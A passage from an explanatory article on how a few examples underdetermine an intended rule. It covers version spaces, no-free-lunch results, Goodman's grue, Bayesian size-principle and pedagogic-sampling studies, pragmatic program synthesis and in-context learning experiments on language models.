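# What a handful of examples specifies about intended behaviour

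## What a few examples leave open

Giving examples is one of the most common ways to specify what a machine should do. A person who wants software to sort messages, reformat dates or answer customers in a certain tone may find it hard to write down the rule but easy to show two or three correctly handled cases. The machine then needs a rule that also covers cases it wasn't shown. Many rules always fit a small set of examples, and those rules disagree about new cases. When more than one rule fits all the examples, the situation is called underdetermination.

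An example here means an input paired with the output its author wants. A rule assigns an output to every possible input. The intended rule is the one the author has in mind, and a rival rule fits the same examples but gives different outputs elsewhere. A disambiguating case is an input on which two rules that fit the examples give different outputs, so the right output rules out at least one of them.

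People give examples to AI systems in four ways. A user can put them in a language model's prompt, and the model then picks up the task with no change to its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. This is called in-context learning. A developer can fine-tune an existing model by training it further on a smaller set of examples, which does change the weights. Someone can give pairs of inputs and outputs to a program synthesiser, software that searches for a program that reproduces them. Some spreadsheets do this when they complete a column from its first few cells. A developer can also write tests or rewards, which score a system's behaviour only in particular situations.

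An ambiguous task is different from an ambiguous input. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) illustrates an ambiguous input with the sentence "the nurse handed the doctor her phone". If the task is to say whose phone it was, the task is clear, but the sentence doesn't contain the answer. In examples like those in the paper's test set, AmbiBench, the sentences are clear but the task is ambiguous. For instance, "The researcher is in the museum" might be labelled X and "The bear is in the meadow" labelled Y. X could stand for a human subject or an indoor location, and the label for "The bear is in the museum" depends on which. Another example might settle this, but a closer reading of the sentences won't.

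### A case small enough to count

Suppose an office wants to forward certain messages to its accounts department, and describes each message by three yes/no features: whether it mentions an invoice, whether it comes from outside the company, and whether it is flagged urgent. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, in that order, 100 is an internal message about an invoice that isn't flagged urgent. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible inputs. A rule assigns yes (forward) or no to each input, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

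A learner's hypothesis space is the set of rules it can consider, which for now contains all 256. The office gives its first example, 111 = yes. Half of the rules give no for that input, so 128 remain. The second example, 000 = no, leaves 64. These 64 make up the version space, the rules in the hypothesis space that fit every example seen so far. Mitchell (1977) introduced the idea in *Version Spaces*, along with a procedure that tracks every surviving rule and removes those that conflict with each new example. He discussed it in connection with Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules in chemical spectroscopy.

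Of the 64 surviving rules, 32 forward the message 100 and 32 don't, because each rule that forwards it has a counterpart that differs only on that message. The same even split holds for each of the other five unseen inputs. A third example leaves 32 rules, which are still evenly split on each of the remaining five inputs, and so on until seven examples leave two rules that disagree about the eighth input. A learner that considers every rule and treats them all alike can therefore only store the answers it received.

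Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, work through the same arithmetic with bowls of oatmeal, which vary in temperature, colour and smell and are either tasty or not. After the learner has tried six of the eight possible bowls, four of the 256 possible labellings remain. Whichever of the four it picks, it gets both remaining bowls right if that labelling is true, one right under two of the others, and neither right under the last, so its average accuracy is one half. The no-free-lunch theorems, which Wolpert and Schaffer proved in the 1990s, extend this to learning in general. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity...* (2023) summarises the result: averaged over all yes/no classification problems, every learner scores exactly 50% on unseen inputs. On this average, a method that predicts a tasty bowl after two bad ones does as well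 as one that predicts a third bad one.

How much that proves is disputed because the result averages over all labellings with equal weight. Equal weighting amounts to assuming that a coin toss settles the label of each unseen input, and nobody could learn anything in such a world. Wolpert held that anyone who uses a particular algorithm has to show that the world favours it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert has to justify the equal weights, and that he never did. They keep a weaker claim that needs no weights: for any procedure that uses only data, there is some situation in which it does badly and another procedure does well. That claim is enough for the office's case. The office's intended rule isn't random and is presumably sensible, but the two examples don't convey that, so a learner that relies on this assumption has to get it from somewhere else.

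Inductive bias is anything besides the examples that makes a learner prefer one rule that fits them over another. In a 1995 survey, Gordon and desJardins distinguish representational bias, which limits the rules a learner can express, from procedural bias, which affects how it searches through them.

Suppose the office's learner has a strong representational bias and can consider only six rules, each of which decides by a single feature or its opposite. The example 111 = yes removes the three opposites and leaves "invoice", "outside sender" and "urgent". The example 000 = no removes nothing, because all three remaining rules already give no for it. Then 100 = yes removes two more and leaves only "invoice". The table adds an intermediate hypothesis space of "and" rules, which require some features to be present and others to be absent, and ignore the rest.

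| Rules the learner can consider | At the start | After 111 = yes | After 000 = no | After 100 = yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every possible labelling | 256 | 128 | 64 | 32 |
| "And" rules | 27 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| One feature, or its opposite | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The same three examples can fully identify the intended rule or leave it almost entirely open, depending on which rules the learner could consider before it saw them. The answer to the third example, 100, also matters. If it had been "no", two single-feature rules and six "and" rules would have fit the examples.

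The only rule left in a version space may still be wrong. The office might really want to forward any message that mentions an invoice *or* comes from outside. This rule fits all three examples, but neither of the two smaller hypothesis spaces contains it. Both learners would then be left with "invoice" as their only candidate and would fail to forward outside messages that don't mention an invoice. Because "invoice" also fits all three examples and no other candidate remains, there would be no sign of the error. If the office then supplied 010 = yes, the version space would become empty, which would mean that one of the labels is wrong or that the intended rule was never among the candidates.

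Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that many standard learning algorithms make this bias explicit. They take two inputs, the data and a model, which is an explicit class of rules that somebody chose for the problem. The algorithms are mathematically guaranteed to do about as well as the chosen class allows. Someone who picks "one feature decides" for the office can be asked to defend that choice. A user who types three examples into a language model makes no such choice, because the bias already exists as a result of the model's architecture and earlier training. Nobody has a list of the rules it favours.

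### Green, grue and the choice of words

To restrict or rank rules, a learner needs some vocabulary for stating them. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in the 1950s how much depends on that vocabulary, with an argument he called the new riddle of induction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* illustrates it with a gemologist whose notebook records many emeralds, all examined before some future time *t* and all green. Goodman defines a thing as "grue" if it is green and examined before *t*, or blue and not examined before *t*. Every emerald in the notebook is therefore both green and grue, so the notebook contains exactly as many instances of "all emeralds are grue" as of "all emeralds are green". But the first generalisation implies that the next emerald examined after *t* will be blue, while the second implies that it will be green. Anyone can define an unlimited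 number of similar words.

Goodman argues that "grue" can't be ruled out just because its definition mentions a date. He introduces a partner word, "bleen", which applies to things examined before *t* that are blue and to things not examined before *t* that are green. For someone who learned "grue" and "bleen" as basic words, "green" means "examined before *t* and grue, or not so examined and bleen", which also mentions a date. The two languages are symmetrical, so no test of grammatical form or definition can show which one is fit for making predictions.

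Most replies hold that some predicates are more natural than others, but they differ over what makes them so. Goodman's own answer was entrenchment. People have used "green" in many past predictions and "grue" in hardly any, so when the two lead to conflicting predictions and fit past observations equally well, people choose "green". Goodman offered this as a description of what people do, not as a proof that they are right to do it. Richard Swinburne proposed that an observer can tell whether a stone is green without knowing the date, but not whether it is grue. W. V. Quine appealed to an inborn sense of similarity, which natural selection may have tuned to the kinds of things that can be predicted successfully. The philosopher of science Norton instead argues that the symmetry between "green" and "grue" holds only in contrived cases, such as a toy world with very few physical facts, or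 a translation of the whole of science into grue-like terms. In those cases, he says, the two descriptions either state the same facts or differ in a way nobody could put into words.

These replies have some force for emeralds, because their colour has a physical basis and the rest of what people know about colour favours "green". They help less with the office's messages, because no science determines which messages belong in accounts. The correct rule is whatever the office intends, and the inborn sense of similarity Quine describes helps only as far as the learner shares it. People share much of that sense, which is probably why the problem seldom comes up when one person shows another three examples.

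Choosing the simplest rule that fits the examples does not settle which rule was intended, because simplicity depends on the features used to describe the inputs. In the office example, suppose we replace the first feature, "mentions an invoice", with "has an odd number of the three original features". This loses no information, because the new feature, the sender and the urgent flag together determine whether the message mentions an invoice. The three examples even keep their codes of 111, 000 and 100. A learner that looks for one deciding feature settles on "invoice" with the old features and "odd number" with the new ones. Each rule is as simple as possible in its own vocabulary and clumsy in the other, and the two disagree on four of the five unseen inputs.

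*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) defines Kolmogorov complexity, a formal measure of simplicity, as the length of the shortest program that generates a given object. This length still depends on the programming language, but switching from one general-purpose language to another changes it by at most a fixed amount, roughly the size of a translator between the two. That amount stops mattering with a great deal of data, but with three examples it can easily exceed the difference in complexity between the intended rule and a rival.

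Relying on simplicity also requires an assumption about the world that the examples don't supply. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) notes that inductive learning by choosing the simplest theory consistent with the examples can be proved to work if one also assumes a general bias towards structured environments. This assumption is often a good one, because most of the rules that people intend have structure and trained networks are measurably biased towards simple rules.

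### Features that always occur together

So far, the remedy for a surviving rival interpretation has been another example, but sometimes more examples don't help. Mucsányi and colleagues describe a training set of images in which shape and colour always coincide. If every circle is red and every square is blue, for instance, a classifier can get every image right by using either shape or colour. They call this underspecification, and adding more red circles would not resolve it.

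If colour replaces shape in any rule that depends on shape, the new rule gives the same answer as the original on every image where the two coincide. Any number of such examples will therefore either fit both rules or exclude both. Improving the learner doesn't change this, because the data contain no difference between the rules for it to detect. Holding back some examples for a test doesn't help either if they come from the same source, because shape and colour coincide in them too and both classifiers classify them all correctly.

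The office could easily be in this position. If every outside message is flagged urgent and no internal message is, only four of the eight possible inputs ever occur. After the office has labelled all four, 16 of the 256 labellings still fit, and they differ only on messages it has never received. This does no harm until one of those messages arrives, such as an outside message without an urgent flag.

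Perfect coincidence is an extreme case. In ordinary cases, according to Tamkin and colleagues, more examples gradually identify the right feature provided the features are "sufficiently decorrelated". Suppose two features agree on 99% of inputs and each example is drawn independently. The chance that no example distinguishes them is 0.99 raised to the number of examples, which is 95% for five examples, about 37% for 100, and less than 1% for 500. So with only a handful of examples, features that nearly always agree are about as hard to tell apart as features that always agree.

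Unrelated features can also match the labels by chance. A feature that behaves like a coin toss has a 1 in 32 chance of matching the labels of five examples, so about 31 of a thousand such features will fit all five. With ten examples, only about one will fit them all. An email or a photograph has far more than a thousand properties a learner could pick up on, though few of them behave like independent coin tosses.

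When two features coincide perfectly in the examples, only outside information can show which one is intended. In their textbook, Mucsányi and colleagues discuss two sources. A developer can add some images in which shape and colour don't coincide, with labels for both, or can give the learner labelled data from the setting where it will be used. The problem gets harder as the share of images that break the pattern shrinks, and it becomes impossible again when that share reaches zero. Labelling the colours in the original training set doesn't help, since the colour labels would just repeat the shape labels. Mucsányi and colleagues complain that conference papers often claim to have solved the impossible version, usually by relying on an unstated assumption. A written instruction can also supply the missing information. The informative instructions in AmbiBench name the deciding feature, so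 two examples no longer leave the choice of feature open.

Inductive bias also breaks the tie, by leading the trained classifier to use colour, shape or some mixture of the two. But the result doesn't show what the developer wanted. A developer who cared about shape and one who cared about colour would have supplied the same red circles and blue squares, and the same training run would have given them the same classifier. That classifier would be wrong for one of them, who would find out only by trying it on something like a blue circle.

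## How the choice of examples changes what they say

So far each example has only eliminated the rules that don't fit it. A learner that knows how someone picked the examples can often infer more from them. Someone who hears that 16, 8, 2 and 64 belong to a certain set of numbers between 1 and 100 will probably guess the powers of 2. The even numbers fit just as well, but four random picks from the fifty even numbers would hardly ever all be powers of 2.

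### The size principle

Tenenbaum, in *Bayesian modeling of human concept learning*, turned this intuition into a formula for learning a concept from positive examples, meaning examples of things that belong to it. Each candidate concept *h* has a prior probability *p(h)*, which reflects how plausible it is before any examples arrive. The likelihood *p(X | h)* is the probability of getting the examples *X* if *h* is the right concept. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the probability of *h* given the examples:

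*p(h | X)* ∝ *p(h)* × *p(X | h)*

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The learner works out the product for every candidate and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Tenenbaum assumes that each example is a random draw from the concept itself. If the concept contains |*h*| things, each of them has a 1/|*h*| chance of being the one drawn, so for *n* examples:

*p(X | h)* = (1/|*h*|)ⁿ if every example belongs to *h*, and 0 otherwise

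A concept that covers few things gives each of them a higher probability than a concept that covers many, and this advantage multiplies with every further example that fits both. Tenenbaum calls this the size principle.

Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare apply the formula to Tenenbaum's number game, which researchers have since given to language models too. A computer program accepts some of the numbers from 1 to 100. The player sees one or more accepted numbers and judges which others the program would accept. "Powers of 2" covers six numbers (2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64) and "even numbers" covers fifty. After 16 alone, the likelihoods are 1/6 and 1/50, which favours "powers of 2" by about 8 to 1. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, the ratio is (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800 to 1, although the three extra examples are also even numbers.

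These odds leave out the priors. "Powers of 2 except 32" also fits the four examples and covers only five numbers, so its likelihood is (6/5)⁴, or about 2, times that of the full set of powers of 2. For the set that contains just the four examples, the ratio is about 5. A learner that went by size alone would always choose the examples themselves and never generalise, so the size principle needs an inductive bias that gives such sets a very low prior. The model in the slides does this by including only 24 mathematical properties, ten decades such as 10–20, and all 5,050 unbroken intervals. It gives the average interval about a fiftieth of the prior weight of a mathematical property. To predict whether the program accepts a new number, the model adds up the posteriors of all the concepts that contain it.

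Twenty people played the game, and how they generalised depended on the examples they saw. After seeing only 16, they generalised loosely by similarity. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, they followed the rule "powers of 2". After 16, 23, 19 and 20, they favoured numbers near 20.

The model accounts for all three patterns. With 16 alone, 1,360 intervals and several mathematical properties fit, and no single candidate dominates, so averaging over them gives a gradual fall-off. With 16, 8, 2 and 64, any interval must include at least the 63 numbers from 2 to 64, so the likelihood of "powers of 2" is about 12,000 times that of the best interval. None of the mathematical properties covers 16, 23, 19 and 20, but the interval from 16 to 23 does, and it contains only eight numbers. Its likelihood is almost 50 times that of the interval from 10 to 30, which keeps the guesses close to the examples.

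### Where the examples came from

The formula is right only if the examples are drawn from the concept, which is called strong sampling. In weak sampling, someone picks things without regard to the concept and then labels them. Every concept that fits the labels has the same likelihood, whatever its size, so an example can only rule out concepts that don't fit its label.

Suppose the office that wants to forward certain messages to accounts supplies four examples marked "yes", all of which mention an invoice and come from outside. The eight kinds of message are equally common, and the rule "invoice" covers four of them while "invoice from outside" covers two. How strongly the same four examples favour the narrower rule depends on how a clerk chose them. If the clerk took them from the accounts department's own folder, each was twice as likely to turn up under the narrower rule, which gives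 odds of 2⁴, or 16 to 1, in its favour. If the clerk took the latest four messages from the general inbox and labelled them, the odds stay at 1 to 1.

People seem to reason this way. Tenenbaum asked six participants to guess a rectangle on a screen from dots inside it. The dots stood for healthy levels of insulin and cholesterol, and the participants knew that the dots were picked at random from the rectangle. Over 216 trials each, they drew rectangles that extended further beyond the dots when the dots were more spread out, and less far when there were more of them. Only the size principle predicted both trends. A learner that assumes weak sampling would leave the same margin every time, and one that picks the smallest fitting rectangle would leave none.

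In word learning, the possible meanings can nest inside each other. A person who points at a Dalmatian and says "fep" could mean Dalmatians, dogs or animals. Three more Dalmatians rule out none of these, but they make "Dalmatians" much more likely, because a random sample of dogs would be unlikely to contain only one breed. In *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (2007), Xu and Tenenbaum tested this with 22 students. The students saw one or three photographs with a made-up name, then picked out the other things with that name from 24 photographs of animals, vegetables and vehicles.

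After a single example, such as a Dalmatian, the students chose 96% of the closest matches (other Dalmatians), 76% of the matches one level up (other dogs) and 9% of the widest matches (other animals), averaged over the three categories. After three Dalmatians, or three equally similar vegetables or vehicles, they chose only 16% of the matches one level up. After three different dogs they chose 91% of those matches, and after three different animals they also chose 87% of the widest matches. A learner that only eliminated meanings inconsistent with the examples would have no reason to narrow its guess after three Dalmatians, as the students did. Xu and Tenenbaum also tested three- and four-year-olds, who helped a puppet pick out toys, and found that they too generalised more readily to matches one level up after varied examples.

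*Infants consider both the sample and the sampling process in inductive generalization* (Gweon, Tenenbaum and Schulz, 2010) describes a follow-up by Xu and Tenenbaum in which preschoolers narrowed a word's meaning only when they had clear signs of strong sampling. Its own experiments tested 15-month-olds for the same sensitivity. An experimenter took blue balls from a transparent-fronted box of blue and yellow balls, squeezed each one to make it squeak, and then handed the infant a yellow ball that didn't squeak. If the infant squeezed the yellow ball, that suggests the infant expected it to squeak.

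The prediction comes from a ratio, *L*, which compares how likely the sample is if all the balls squeak with how likely it is if only the blue ones do:

*L* = βⁿ / (α + (1 − α)βⁿ)

Here β is the share of blue balls in the box, *n* is the number drawn, and α is the infant's prior probability that the experimenter takes only squeaky balls. If all the balls squeak, the probability of drawing *n* blue ones in a row is βⁿ, because choosing squeaky balls is then the same as choosing any ball. If only blue balls squeak, an experimenter who picks squeaky balls is certain to draw *n* blue ones, and one who picks at random does so with probability βⁿ. Gweon and colleagues set α to one half where the infants had no clue how the balls were chosen, to 0 where the balls fell out at random, and to 1 where the experimenter visibly searched for them.

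| Box | Blue balls shown | How they came out | *L* | Infants who squeezed the yellow ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 blue, 4 yellow | 3 | By hand | 0.59 | 80% |
| 4 blue, 12 yellow | 3 | By hand | 0.03 | 33% and 38% (two groups) |
| 4 blue, 12 yellow | 2 | By hand | 0.12 | 47% |
| 4 blue, 12 yellow | 1 | By hand | 0.40 | 82% (two groups) |
| 4 blue, 12 yellow | 3 | Shaken out of the box | 1.00 | 76% |
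| 12 blue, 4 yellow | 3 | By hand, after a visible search | 0.42 | 73% |

In one of the groups that saw a single blue ball, the experimenter squeezed it six times, so the difference between one ball and three wasn't due to seeing more squeezing. Each group had only about 15 to 17 infants. Davis and Marcus (2014), in *The Hypothesis Space in Gweon, Tenenbaum, and Schulz (2010)*, counted more than 7,560 reasonable Bayesian models based on other choices of hypotheses, so the good fit is weak evidence for this particular formula. The effect of shaking the box doesn't depend on the formula, though. The infants saw the same three blue balls from the same mostly yellow box, and about twice as many squeezed the yellow ball when the blue ones had fallen out by chance.

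### Random examples and chosen ones

The standard answer to how many random examples are enough comes from the theory of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. The theory assumes that the examples and all future inputs are independent random draws from one source, that the intended rule is in the hypothesis space, and that the learner returns some rule that fits every example. A rule's error is its chance of getting the next input from that source wrong.

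Take a rule whose error is greater than ε. Its chance of getting one random example right is less than 1 − ε, so its chance of surviving *m* examples is less than (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−ε*m*). If there are |*H*| rules in the hypothesis space, the chance that any such bad rule survives is at most |*H*| times that. To keep this below a chosen risk δ, it is enough to have:

*m* ≥ (ln |*H*| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

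The office's smallest hypothesis space had six rules, each deciding by one feature or its opposite. For an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence, the formula gives (1.79 + 3.00)/0.1, which rounds up to 48 examples.

A teacher who knows the intended rule can identify it for a learner with two examples. In the office's code, where the digits stand for invoice, outside sender and urgent, a teacher whose rule is "invoice" can show 100 = yes and 111 = yes. The first example fits "invoice", "not from outside" and "not urgent", and the second rules out the last two. One example is never enough, because every labelled input fits three of the six rules. The teaching dimension of a hypothesis space is the number of well-chosen examples needed to identify its hardest rule, so here it is 2.

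| Rules the learner can consider | Number of rules | Random examples the bound asks for | Examples a teacher needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every possible labelling | 256 | 86 | 8 |
| "And" rules | 27 | 63 | 4 |
| One feature, or its opposite | 6 | 48 | 2 |

Random examples often do better than this comparison suggests. If the eight kinds of message are equally common, each wrong rule among the six fails on at least half of them, and seven random examples rule out everything but the intended rule about 97% of the time. The bound is 48 because it has to hold for every possible mix of messages, including mixes where a wrong rule fails only slightly more than 10% of the time. A learner that can choose which inputs to ask about may also need far fewer examples.

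A more serious limit is that the bound covers only inputs like the ones sampled. If "outside sender" and "urgent" always coincide in the source, both rules count as equally accurate, and the guarantee doesn't cover the first outside message that isn't flagged urgent. A teacher could make up such a message and label it, even if the inbox never contained one.

The teacher's choice of two examples also depends on knowing which rules the learner will consider. The examples single out "invoice" for a learner with six candidate rules, but they leave 64 labellings open for a learner that considers every possible one. People who give examples to a language model don't know which rules it will consider.

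### Asking why someone picked these examples

Strong sampling assumes that the giver draws examples at random from inside the concept. A helpful giver chooses them to lead the learner to the right concept. *The diversity effect in inductive reasoning depends on sampling assumptions* points out that some experiments contrast strong with weak sampling and others contrast helpful with random sampling, and that a learner can draw different conclusions in the two cases.

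Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) illustrate the difference with a toy with many parts, some of which may do something. If a person tries a few parts at random, the results provide no evidence about the untried parts. But if a teacher who knows the toy demonstrates one function and stops, the learner has some reason to think there are no others.

Program synthesis has put this kind of reasoning to use. A synthesiser usually chooses among fitting programs by some built-in preference, which can misfire. Pu, Ellis and colleagues (2020), in *Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication*, describe an earlier system that avoided fixed text wherever it could. From the example "Richard Feynman" → "Mr Feynman", it took the "r" of "Mr" from "Richard", and so it turned "Stephen Wolfram" into "Ms Wolfram". Pu and colleagues instead have the synthesiser consider why a helpful user would have given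 these examples. They use the rational speech acts framework, which Frank and Goodman introduced in 2012 to model how listeners work out what a speaker means. It has three steps, where *h* is a program and *D* a set of examples:

*L₀(h | D)* = 1 / (number of programs that fit *D*) if *h* fits *D*, and 0 otherwise

*S₁(D | h)* ∝ *L₀(h | D)*

*L₁(h | D)* ∝ *S₁(D | h)*

*L₀* is a literal listener, which gives equal weight to every program that fits the examples. *S₁* is a speaker who wants to convey the program *h* and prefers examples that would lead *L₀* to it. *L₁* is a pragmatic listener, which assumes that *S₁* chose the examples and favours the programs for which *S₁* would have been most likely to choose them.

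Pu and colleagues work through a game with a row of four cells, in which the hidden concept is an unbroken line of occupied cells. The speaker reveals that the second and third cells are occupied. Four lines fit: those two cells alone, those two plus the first, those two plus the fourth, and the whole row. The literal listener gives each of them 25%. The pragmatic listener gives the two cells alone 31%, the line that adds the first cell 28%, the line that adds the fourth 21% and the whole row 19%. The whole row falls below 25% because a speaker who wanted it could have revealed the second and fourth cells, which would have left two candidates instead of four. Two examples and one round of this reasoning make the intended line, the two cells alone, the most likely answer, but only by a small margin.

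The effect of how examples are chosen can add up over several examples. Pu and colleagues had 48 people describe coloured patterns on a grid to a literal and a pragmatic synthesiser, and found that people communicated more efficiently with the pragmatic one. In *The Usability of Pragmatic Communication in Regular Expression Synthesis* (2023), Vaithilingam, Pu and Glassman compared the two kinds of synthesiser on regular expressions, patterns that match some strings of text and reject others. Using the same interface for both, participants got the pragmatic synthesiser to the right pattern in 57 of 60 tasks, compared with 29 of 60 for the literal one. Half of the tasks with the pragmatic synthesiser took just three examples.

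The exact calculation compares every program with every possible example, so it only works for small sets of programs. *Amortizing Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Rankings* (2024) replaces it with a single ranking of programs computed in advance. The ranking was fast enough for live use with 3,500 regular expressions, and users again succeeded more often and with fewer examples than with a literal synthesiser.

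Vaduguru, Fried and Pu (2023), in *Generating Pragmatic Examples to Train Neural Program Synthesizers*, train a neural network to infer programs from examples chosen to be informative. One model generates examples for a known program, and another infers programs from examples. The training set keeps the examples that best single out the right program. Eleven people then tried to convey 340 regular expressions in total, with up to ten examples for each. They succeeded 66% of the time with this synthesiser, 43% with one trained on random examples, and 59% with one trained on 400 sets of examples written by people.

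In one task the target pattern was a 4 followed by at least two As, and the user's only example was a 4 followed by a long run of As. The literal model returned "one or more As". The pragmatic model returned "two or more", which was correct. A user who wanted "4A" to match would probably have included it as an example.

### When the giver chose carelessly

All of these inferences depend on the learner being right about how the giver chose the examples. A person teaching the concept "dog" may show three Dalmatians because those were the dog photographs on their phone. A learner that takes them for a random sample of the concept, or for a teacher's selection, will wrongly conclude that other dogs don't count. Extra examples from the same phone will make it more confident in this mistake.

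Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked whether it is worse to treat a teacher as someone who isn't teaching, or the reverse. In their example, a robot watches a person walk to a goal and has to work out whether walking on the grass is allowed. It already knows that the pavement is fine. When grass is allowed, a person who is just walking takes either route equally often, but a person who is teaching always crosses the grass to show that it is allowed.

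Suppose the robot starts with even odds that grass is off limits, and the person keeps to the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes the person is just walking, raises the probability that grass is off limits to 2/3. A pedagogic robot, which assumes the person is teaching, becomes certain of it. If the person was just walking, that certainty is unjustified, because they would have kept to the pavement half the time even if grass were allowed.

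Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry is general when the person and the robot share the same goal. Write *U*(person, robot) for how well a pair does. Then:

*U*(teaching, pedagogic) ≥ *U*(teaching, literal) ≥ *U*(not teaching, literal) ≥ *U*(not teaching, pedagogic)

The first and last steps hold because each robot is the best response to the kind of person it assumes. The middle step holds because, with a literal robot, a person who teaches does at least as well as a person who doesn't. The worst of the four pairings is therefore a robot that assumes the person is teaching when they aren't.

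Data from people supported the pedagogic robot even less. Sixty participants moved through a grid of tiles in three colours, each of which was either safe or took away points, and some participants knew that a learner would study their route. The robot had to infer which colours were safe. As the proof predicts, the pedagogic robot did worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. But even with people who were trying to teach, it did slightly worse than the literal robot, though not statistically significantly so. Milli and Dragan suspect that people vary in how much they teach, and that this hurts the pedagogic robot more than the literal one. It made no difference when the robot estimated how pedagogic each person was.

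This looks at odds with the success of pragmatic synthesisers, and feedback is a likely explanation for the difference. In the regular expression study by Vaduguru and colleagues, users saw the current guess after every example and could choose the next one to correct it, so they could learn how the synthesiser interpreted their examples. The participants in the grid gave a demonstration and got no feedback from the robot. A developer who hands over a fixed batch of examples is closer to the second case, so a literal reading is probably safer unless the developer is known to have chosen the examples carefully.

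### Ambiguous and identifying examples for language models

For a language model, the choice of examples in the prompt can matter more than their number. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of "Japan → Tokyo, France → Paris", which fits both "capital" and "largest city", so "USA" could lead to either Washington or New York. "Australia → Sydney, Turkey → Istanbul" rules out "capital", because each city is its country's largest but not its capital.

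Tong and colleagues used two tasks: naming the sport that goes with a country, and naming the person who goes with a company, such as its founder. For each task they wrote ten "ambiguous" pairs, which several rules could explain, and ten "identifying" pairs, which point much more clearly to one rule. They drew two, four or eight pairs from one of these sets, added a new country or company, and counted an answer as correct if it matched the expected one exactly. The test questions were the same for both sets. They ran 100 prompts per condition and repeated this five times, on a smaller and a larger model, Qwen-30B-A3B and Qwen-235B-A22B.

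| Task | Examples in the prompt | Smaller model, ambiguous | Smaller model, identifying | Larger model, ambiguous | Larger model, identifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sport | 2 | 12% | 18% | 27% | 42% |
| Sport | 4 | 15% | 41% | 27% | 54% |
| Sport | 8 | 16% | 56% | 20% | 60% |
| Person | 2 | 74% | 91% | 71% | 94% |
| Person | 4 | 78% | 95% | 71% | 93% |
| Person | 8 | 82% | 99% | 65% | 85% |

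Identifying examples gave higher accuracy than ambiguous ones in all twelve comparisons. The gap widened with more examples only in the sport task, where it reached about 40 points for both models, although Tong and colleagues write that it generally widens. In the person task it stayed at roughly 17 to 23 points. Extra ambiguous examples helped the smaller model a little but did not help the larger one, which scored 20% on sports and 65% on people with eight of them, lower than with two. Two identifying examples did better than eight ambiguous ones, except on sports with the smaller model, where the scores were about the same.

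The pools are small, so a prompt with eight examples uses most of a pool, and a few odd pairs could change the results. The identifying pairs are also more distinctive, such as a country and its traditional sport, and they may have helped by being more familiar to the models as well as by narrowing the rule. The experiment also doesn't show whether the models considered why someone had picked those pairs, since a learner that only drops rules that don't fit the examples would also do better with the identifying pool.

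## Preferring the simplest rule that fits

When several rules fit the examples and a learner knows nothing about how the examples were chosen, a common tie-breaker is to take the simplest rule. Program synthesisers do this because their developers built the preference in. Some language models seem to have learned this preference in training, though the evidence is mixed.

### Rankings in program synthesis

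Programming by example is the synthesis of programs from a few input-output pairs. *Towards Bottom-Up Enumeration in miniKanren via Pruning and Memoization* (2026) describes it as searching a fixed grammar of possible programs for any program that agrees with every pair. Given 2 → 4, 3 → 9 and 4 → 16, the synthesiser should return *x* × *x*. The expression *x* × *x* + (*x* − 2)(*x* − 3)(*x* − 4) also fits, because the added product is zero for 2, 3 and 4, but for 5 the whole expression gives 31 instead of 25. A synthesiser that tries short expressions before long ones finds *x* × *x* first and stops there.

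Many synthesisers use a more elaborate ranking. *Quantitative Programming by Examples* (2019) defines a ranking function as one that assigns a positive number to every program in the language and to every part of a program. The synthesiser returns the highest-ranked program that fits all the examples. Developers can write this function by hand, for instance by giving shorter programs higher scores, or train it on past tasks to estimate which program a user wants.

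The same paper gives a simplified version of the language behind FlashFill, Excel's column-completion feature. A program in this language joins pieces of text, each either fixed or copied from the input. It can locate the text to copy by counting characters or by matching a pattern. There are 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways to cut an output of *n* characters into pieces. If the language offers, say, five ways to produce each piece, then 5 × 6ⁿ⁻¹ programs fit a single example. That is 1,080 programs for an output of four characters and about 50 million for ten. Many of these programs behave identically on every input, but many others give different outputs on some inputs.

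A user may need several examples to rule out shorter programs that also fit. Peleg, Shoham and Yahav (2017), in *Programming Not Only by Example*, describe a user who wants the most frequent pair of adjacent letters in a string, and who gives a long string whose most frequent pair is "bd". The string also ends in "bd", so the synthesiser offers a program that returns the last two characters. A second example rules this out, and the next program returns the second and third characters. After a third example, the synthesiser offers a program that returns the alphabetically first of nearly all the pairs. The user needs four examples because the intended program has to count pairs and is longer than any of these.

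Kumar, Guttula and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Intent Detection in User Provided Annotations for Programming by Examples Systems*, describe a similar failure in PROSE, Microsoft's toolkit for programming by example. A user wants everything after the underscore and gives three examples:

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| ABCD_12 | 12 |
| BDJ_535 | 535 |
| GE_443 | 443 |

PROSE picks a program that extracts the last number. It returns 2345 for the new input B_DS2345, but the user wanted DS2345. All three examples have only digits after the underscore, so more examples like them wouldn't help. Replacing the third with GE_D443 → D443 would rule out the programs that extract a number.

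Kumar and colleagues note that rankings like this one favour short, simple programs. But "the last number" isn't obviously simpler than "everything after the underscore". Which is shorter depends on the operations the language provides, just as the simplest rule for the office's messages depended on how the office described them.

Rankings still work well for ordinary spreadsheet tasks. With the hand-made ranking in *Learning Semantic String Transformations from Examples* (2012), every benchmark task needed at most three examples. A later machine-learned ranking cut the average number of examples FlashFill needed from 4.17 to 1.48 on more than 175 tasks, and one example was enough for 74% of them. These tasks came from Excel's developers and from help forums, so the results show that the rankings suit typical spreadsheet requests. The rankings help less with unusual requests.

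### A preference acquired in training

Training can produce something that works like a ranking of rules in a language model, even though nobody writes one into it. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues, 2025) tested this with tasks in which a complex class of rules contains a simpler class.

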